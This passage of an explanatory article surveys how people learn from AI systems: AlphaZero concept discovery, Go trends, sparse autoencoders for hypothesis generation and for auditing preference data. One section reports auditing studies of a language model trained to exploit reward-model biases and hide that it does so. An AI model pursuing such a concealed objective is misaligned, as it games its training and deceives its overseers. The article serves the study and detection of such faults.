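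The real layers are much larger. Schut and colleagues chose two late ones, with about 16,000 activations each, because activations there were more varied for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games, though only by 3% to 5%. Research on another chess model also suggests that late layers are a sensible place to look. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones.

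### Removing what is useless or already known

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching because they either represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% in a match between them, so the differences pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

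They then tested whether each concept was teachable, using another AI as the student. For each vector they collected prototypes, which are positions where the inequalities hold and which therefore illustrate the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that understood chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes by reducing

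loss = sum over training positions of KL(teacher's move probabilities, student's move probabilities)

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Finally, they counted how often student and teacher chose the same move in prototypes the student had not seen.

A student can improve just because its teacher is stronger, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. With the right prototypes, a student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of positions as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the researchers attribute to requiring the student to start below 20%.

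The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took the main directions in which activations vary across human games, and the main directions for AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of each kind and compared the errors:

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

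A high novelty score shows that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, as AlphaZero's network represents them. It does not prove that people lack the idea, because grandmasters might understand it but rarely reach positions that call for it. Novelty is also only a proxy for surprise, since no one asked the players in advance what they expected.

### Four grandmasters and a hundred puzzles

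*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Neither version shows which player got which score.

Each player received three or four concepts that no other player saw, with four puzzles per concept in each test. In Phase 1, they chose a move in every position and described their thinking. In Phase 2, they reviewed the same positions with AlphaZero's calculated continuations. In Phase 3, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were assigned to the tests at random. The players were not told what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and the only explanation they got was the moves.

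| Grandmaster | Solved in Phase 1 | Solved in Phase 3 | Extra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The fourth player improved by one puzzle. In the 2023 version, this player's final score is 44%, or 7 out of 16. The journal version counts only 15 puzzles but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points.

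Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, which is encouraging but not strong evidence, because this would happen at most about one time in 16 if each were as likely to get worse as to get better.

The journal version also reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, looks too small. Of the 13 concepts, eight improved, three stayed the same and two got worse, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of whole-number changes matching these results has a standard error of at least about 0.3. Even at 0.3, the average gain would probably be real, but far less certain than reported.

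### A detour with a bishop

In one Phase 1 puzzle, a grandmaster playing White chose 9.Be3, which means moving a bishop to e3 on move nine. This is a natural move because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5 instead. Black can then chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

The pawn on h6 weakens the position around Black's king, even though White seems to have gained nothing. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't. Like a counterfactual explanation, this comparison changes only one thing, which shows why the detour matters.

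Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. In one line, it prepares a sacrifice of the pawn in front of White's own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

It is hard to say what the player learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they admit that the common element in the two puzzles may not be obvious. They also compared the vector with named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but a player could not work out from either label that a bishop should go to g5.

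The 2023 version also describes a concept that did not carry over to new positions. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn push to g4, in a Phase 1 puzzle. In a Phase 3 puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero chose 18.a4, a pawn push on the other side of the board. The grandmaster rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5. The paper does not record which move the grandmaster preferred, but the grandmaster evidently considered 18.a4 and disagreed with AlphaZero about what would happen next.

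### Did they learn the concepts?

In the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger makes a similar point about the bishop puzzle, arguing that strong players often know a concept and see that it applies, but miss a critical move later in the line. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. The hard part is seeing, several moves ahead, that a queen sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. If that is why the grandmasters missed these moves, AlphaZero's advantage was in calculation, and the lesson may have taught them little new.

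The grandmasters could still have improved by learning what kind of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero broke the usual principles, a player may look harder for strange moves afterwards, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look for non-obvious moves. The study had no control group to test this. In Phase 2, a suitable one would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the AI students did. Training AI students on a concept's prototypes also improved their play in unrelated positions, so part of the benefit was general.

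The scores also depend on what counts as correct. A puzzle was solved if the player's move matched AlphaZero's, but under the rules in the 2023 version, the right move for the wrong reason counted as a mistake. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its move is usually a good standard. But counting matches doesn't measure how much worse the other moves were, and the best move against perfect play isn't always the best one against a person. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's move led to a draw, and a grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move". A player who hopes a human opponent will make a mistake might sensibly choose a different move.

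Every concept in the study had also passed the novelty filter. The grandmasters were never taught a familiar concept that was equally hard to apply, so we don't know whether they would have gained more from one. The study gives some evidence that experts can learn from surprising explanations, but none that they learn more from them than from expected ones. Not all the puzzles were surprising to the players, who solved a quarter of them before the lesson.

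### Go players with and without the engine

Professional games provide far more data than four volunteers can. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality in Go was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the same kind of learning as AlphaGo came out. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved much more than older ones.

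In a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, Go players with access to the new software improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not. This is good evidence that experts can learn from a program stronger than they are, and the grandmaster study lacks a comparison of this kind. A separate study by Shin and colleagues found that more novel play was associated with better decisions after these programs arrived. This could be because people learned from surprising moves, but players who only copied the software would also have become better and more original, without understanding why the moves worked, because many of the strong moves it recommended were new.

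In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues found that elite players improved steadily from 1985 to 2021, but that the arrival of programs like AlphaZero made no significant difference to the best of them. The study compared 11.6 million of the players' decisions with the choices of the best engines. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but a new style does not necessarily produce better moves.

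One likely reason for the contrast is that top chess players had already trained for over a decade with engines they couldn't beat, so AlphaZero had less to add. Go players had no such engine before 2016. The chess data also end in 2021, and AlphaZero's first 210 published games came out only in 2017 and 2018.

Go professionals have changed their style too. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", which is how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one place affects several others. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose significantly, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed high, close to the level of strong engines. Greater skill alone can't explain this, because among amateurs, better players' games have less tension.

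Cerioli and colleagues conclude that learning from AI drove the change, but the rise began around 2008, eight years before any program beat a top professional. They point out that the rise coincided with an earlier generation of Go programs. Those programs were far from superhuman, so something else may have started the trend. Players may also have adopted a style they can't fully manage. In balanced positions, their error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

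### Adding words to the moves

In all of these cases, people learned mainly from moves. That may be enough for grandmasters, who can work out the reasons for themselves. But *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences engines recommend are often too difficult for most players, especially non-experts. Schut and colleagues chose the strongest players they could find partly because they expected weaker players to need a different kind of teaching.

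Newer systems can explain their advice in words. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a strong chess network, which produces no text itself, to a small language model, and called the result QUEEN. For each position, QUEEN writes out the best move, the likely continuation and the reasons for preferring that move to the alternatives. They trained QUEEN by having it analyse the positions that would follow its leading candidate moves, combine those analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learn from the result. Over seven rounds of training, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast online games.

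*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about inventive AI systems, expresses the hope that such explanations will help people learn faster from surprising moves. Bhaskar and colleagues measured how well QUEEN plays, how well it solves puzzles, and how coherent another language model rated its prose, but not whether its explanations help people learn. A system can do well on all three measures and still give reasons that had little to do with its choice of move, or reasons that a learner believes but can't apply. The design of the grandmaster study could be used to test this. In Phase 2, half the players would see only the moves, and the other half would also see a written explanation. Both groups would then face new positions without help.

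## Searching models and data for concepts nobody had named

Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero by comparing its preferred plans with worse ones, then discarded concepts that fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's own. Most models and datasets contain no plans to compare. To find a hidden fault in an ordinary model, an engineer usually has to suspect something first, which is why older methods missed image shortcuts nobody had thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, instead starts by producing a list of possible concepts, and people then check which of them matter.

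### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers. The list holds a lot of information, but each number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE converts the list into a new one, often longer, in which almost every number is zero. The idea is that a large collection of texts may cover thousands of concepts, but a single headline involves only a few.

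Each number in the new list is an SAE feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the network calculates and learns them:

1. An encoder multiplies the original list, x, by learned weights and adds constants, which gives a value for each SAE feature.
2. It sets negative values to zero. Some versions also keep only the few largest values. The result is the new list, z.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original. Each SAE feature has a direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value in z and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get x̂.
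4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second is the sum of the values in z times λ, which sets how strongly training discourages non-zero values. Versions that keep only the largest values don't need the second term.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and an SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x perfectly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 and the second has a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours the second.

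Nobody yet knows what C means. To find out, researchers show another language model some texts in which C is high and some in which it is low, and ask how the two groups differ. The answer, such as "mentions being surprised", becomes the label for C.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly in several large tests. Peng and colleagues describe one with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform classifiers that used the language model's activations. In a test with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. The same study compared ways to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, when a user asked where to go that day. Putting the instruction in the prompt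 worked better than increasing the value of the SAE feature. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that the researchers in these tests named the concept in advance. A rebuilt list contains less information than the original, so it is a poor starting point for detecting a concept one can already name. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that researchers haven't named beforehand.

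One of their examples is a study of how a language model writes rhymes. After the model had written a line ending in "grab it" and before it began the next one, SAE features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Experiments that intervened on the model confirmed this. When the same researchers looked at how a model adds 36 and 59, they found features that few people would have thought to test for, including one for a sum ending in 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and 50.

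An "unknown" concept in this sense can be familiar. Everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that it affects how many people click on a headline. The unintuitive words in Amazon reviews are similar, since people knew the word "problems" but not its connection with happy customers. The AlphaZero project, in contrast, looked for ideas that humans lacked altogether.

The distinction fits the results that Peng and colleagues cite, but they drew it after seeing those results. Their other main example of success also comes from members of the same group. They acknowledge that newer studies have had more success with known concepts.

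### What makes people click on a headline

That success story is a method for generating hypotheses. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, applied it to headlines from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown its visitors different headlines for the same article. They wanted to know what distinguished the headlines that got more clicks. The method has four steps:

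1. Train an SAE on the headlines without telling it which ones got more clicks.
2. Select the 20 SAE features that best predict clicks. A regression gives each feature a weight and minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights. Raising the penalty reduces more weights to zero, and the researchers adjusted it until exactly 20 features remained.
3. Label each of these features. A language model compares ten texts with a high value and ten with a low one, and proposes a concept. It does this three times. Another model then tries to use each label to tell 100 high-value texts from 100 low-value ones, and the researchers keep the label that works best.
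4. Test the labels on 4,400 pairs of headlines that played no part in the earlier steps. A language model reads each headline and decides whether it contains the concept. The researchers then check whether the concept predicts clicks when all 20 are in the same regression.

The last step uses only the words of the label, not the SAE. Because it tests 20 concepts at once, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none mattered. Movva and colleagues therefore required p < 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20.

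Fifteen of the 20 concepts passed. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, as did those about embarrassing situations. Headlines that asked the reader a question or were about actions that help a community got fewer clicks, which an editor might not have expected.

These are still associations. Upworthy randomly chose which headline a visitor saw, so the headlines caused the difference in clicks. But a headline with a question usually differs from the one it was tested against in other ways too. Isolating the effect of the question would require pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they contain one.

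### How much a label can lose

Movva and colleagues also prove how far a label can fall short of the SAE feature it describes. They measure predictiveness by a separation score, which for headlines is the difference in how often those with and without the concept win. If S(Z) is the score of the SAE feature and S(Ẑ) the score of its label, then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − agreement) / share of texts without the concept

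Agreement is the lower of two figures: how often the SAE feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. (The exact denominator is the share of texts without the concept or the share where the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller.)

Suppose an SAE feature has a score of 0.20 and the concept is absent from 90% of texts. If agreement is 0.95, δ is 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.06, so the label must score at least 0.14. If agreement is 0.84, δ is about 0.18 and the guaranteed score drops to 0.02. The real labels were closer to the second case, since their average F1 score was 0.84 and agreement as defined here cannot exceed F1. The separation scores of the confirmed headline concepts ranged from 0.09 to 0.26. Under the theorem, better labels get a stronger guarantee, but in practice the guarantee is very weak, so the researchers had to test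 the labels directly.

### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues ran the same test on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the outcome was the star rating, and on speeches in the US Congress, where it was the speaker's party. They compared their method with three others. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its parts. BERTopic groups the texts by topic. HypoGeniC shows a language model some examples with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each dataset:

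| Confirmed hypotheses | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

To save money, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC only part of the data on reviews and speeches. The smaller samples can't explain the gap on headlines, where both methods had the full training set. The SAE also made a difference. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports that without an SAE, the best version of the method had only 30 of its 60 hypotheses confirmed, and its labels were less accurate (average F1 of 0.64).

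People can learn nothing from a hypothesis even if it predicts well. On the restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted ratings slightly better than the SAE's. But its most predictive hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which only restates that the rating is low. The SAE found more specific reasons, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Three researchers rated the confirmed hypotheses about headlines and speeches. They judged 24 of the SAE's 30 helpful, and 23 both helpful and easy to interpret. The next best method had seven that were both.

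Movva and colleagues then checked whether the findings were new. Of the 100 hypotheses they generated for the speeches, 33 passed the test. Of those, 28 still predicted the speaker's party when the regression included 300 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to one party or the other. For the headlines, all 15 confirmed concepts still predicted clicks after the researchers accounted for five hypotheses from an earlier study. The researchers compared the findings with published lists but didn't ask political scientists or editors what they expected, so we don't know how many of the findings would have surprised these experts.

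SAEs may not remain the best way to do this for long. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that a newer system, in which AI agents propose and test hypotheses, found more valid hypotheses than the SAE method at every dataset size.

### Surprising preferences in human feedback

The same approach can find faults in the data that developers use to train language models. Much of this data consists of votes, in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained SAEs on the difference between the two answers, so that each SAE feature represented a way in which answers differ, such as whether they use emojis. They kept a label only if it significantly matched the SAE feature on pairs that they had not used to write it. They then estimated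 how each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, for answers of equal length:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |

When the researchers read the answers behind the first row, they found that people were voting against answers that had correctly refused toxic requests, often in favour of unsafe ones. A model trained on these votes would learn to prefer the unsafe answers.

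They tested this by reversing the votes on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and training a small model on the result to pick the best of several answers. On a set of safety questions where guessing would give 25%, the model was right 8.9% of the time with the original votes and 46.2% with the corrected ones. Its performance on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not clearly change. Earlier researchers had noticed that training on LMArena votes made models less safe, and the SAE helped identify which votes were responsible. An existing method that asks a language model to describe the preferences did not find these preferences.

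People could easily misread the sustainability label, even though it is correct. The examples suggest that voters disliked mentions of sustainability because they had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A developer who read only the label might have concluded that the voters disliked environmentalism and corrected a political bias that did not exist. In fact, 75% of the voters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The real risk is that a model will learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

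### Faces and judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for unnamed concepts in mug shots. They trained an algorithm to predict from the photos which defendants a judge would jail before trial. To see what it had learned, they used an image generator to alter faces gradually so that the predicted risk of jail rose or fell. People compared the altered faces and described the difference in their own words. They named two features, a well-groomed look and a heavy face, and judges were less likely to jail defendants with either one.

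The researchers then had other people rate real mug shots for these qualities. Both qualities still predicted judges' decisions after the analysis accounted for race, other demographic details, and traits psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks. This surprising finding is about the judges, and the model only helped reveal it. The photographs alone can't show whether judges respond to grooming or to something that goes with it, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

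People had to name the difference between the faces, and the researchers had to decide which names to test. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, objects that such choices let researchers pick the hypotheses they would like to be true. Carlson instead tests every SAE feature before anyone has named it, and labels only those that pass. A typical SAE has about 10,000 features, so if none mattered, about 500 would still pass a 5% threshold by chance. The method therefore uses stricter tests that limit the probability of more than a chosen number of false discoveries.

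### Finding a planted fault

Researchers usually don't know what faults a real model has, so they can't tell how many a tool has missed. Some therefore plant a fault and ask other people to find it. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong.

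Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included SAEs, searches through the training data, and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data. The experiment shows that people can use SAE features in a successful investigation, but not how much the features improve the success rate, because the teams that had an SAE also had other advantages. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their tools on it.

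*AuditBench* (2026) compares success with and without tools, but its investigator was an AI agent. The agent made ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right. On one group of models, which had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that only helped the agent question the model worked best.

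This result seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts, since finding a hidden behaviour means discovering one. One possible explanation is that an SAE trained before somebody planted the fault has no feature for it. Another is that the agent was bad at picking the important feature out of thousands. In the headline study, data on clicks was used to pick the important features, but an investigator who doesn't know what the fault is has no such outcome to predict.

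Planted faults may also be a poor guide to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how well tools reveal a planted fault depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether tools that succeed with planted faults also succeed with behaviour that arises naturally. The unsafe votes on LMArena arose naturally, but they were in a dataset, not a model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose Google DeepMind team moved away from SAEs, also found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing spurious correlations in poor datasets.

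### When the label is wrong

All of these methods rely on language models to label SAE features, and a surprising label may be a bad one. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of an SAE feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would be too broad, because it would cover nearly all the texts that activate the feature but also many that do not.

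In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often such labels fail. Three experts used the team's software to diagnose 16,384 SAE features from the language model Gemma 2, each labeled by three different language models. The experts judged that only 45–51% of the features had labels that described them well. The most common problem, affecting 43–46%, was that the texts that activated a feature had nothing in common, so no label could have been right.

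Other failures were harder to see. One SAE feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. An expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features. Someone who trusted the labels might conclude that the model treats "state" as a special idea, when the SAE had divided the words arbitrarily.

Developers often check a feature's label by having a language model use it to predict which texts will activate the feature, then accepting the label if it scores high. When Kim and colleagues relied only on these scores, they accepted 58% of the meaningless features as well explained. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that these scores also make it hard to tell a bad label from a bad feature.

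The experts' percentages are rough. Each expert assigned a final category to about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Measured against a reference set of 233 features, a single expert's results were only slightly better than the automatic scores (macro-F1 of 0.37–0.41 against 0.36), while the three experts' combined results reached 0.62. The reference labels are also open to dispute, because one of the paper's authors settled them with the help of a language model.

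Expectations affected the experts too. One expert read the proposed labels before the texts and later reversed three decisions as a result. The two who first looked for a pattern themselves did not have this problem.

### Testing the words on new data

Two things help explain how 45 of 60 hypotheses passed their tests even if half the labels are unreliable. First, Movva and colleagues selected SAE features that predicted something, and meaningless features seldom do. Second, the final test doesn't depend on the SAE. Suppose a feature responds to stories about animals, but a language model labels it "mentions being surprised". The researchers then check whether new headlines that mention surprise get more clicks. If so, the hypothesis is right about headlines even though the label is wrong about the feature. Otherwise the hypothesis fails, and the wrong label doesn't lead to a false finding.

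Testing on new data is essential because the method searches many SAE features for those that best fit the outcome, and some will fit by chance. On the data used for the search, these look as good as features that really predict the outcome. Of the 60 hypotheses the method chose as most predictive, a quarter failed on new data.

This protection is weaker when the goal is to debug a model. The claim that the model responds to surprise can be false even if surprise predicts clicks. To test it, an engineer has to intervene, as the researchers did in the rhyming study and Ravuru and Srivastava did with the word "never".

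Testing on new data from the same source also can't expose a shortcut like the hospital tag or a misleading pattern like the one for asthma. A method that searches for predictive concepts would have found both and confirmed them on that data. But it would also have named them, so a doctor who saw "history of asthma" listed as a reason for low risk could have asked why.
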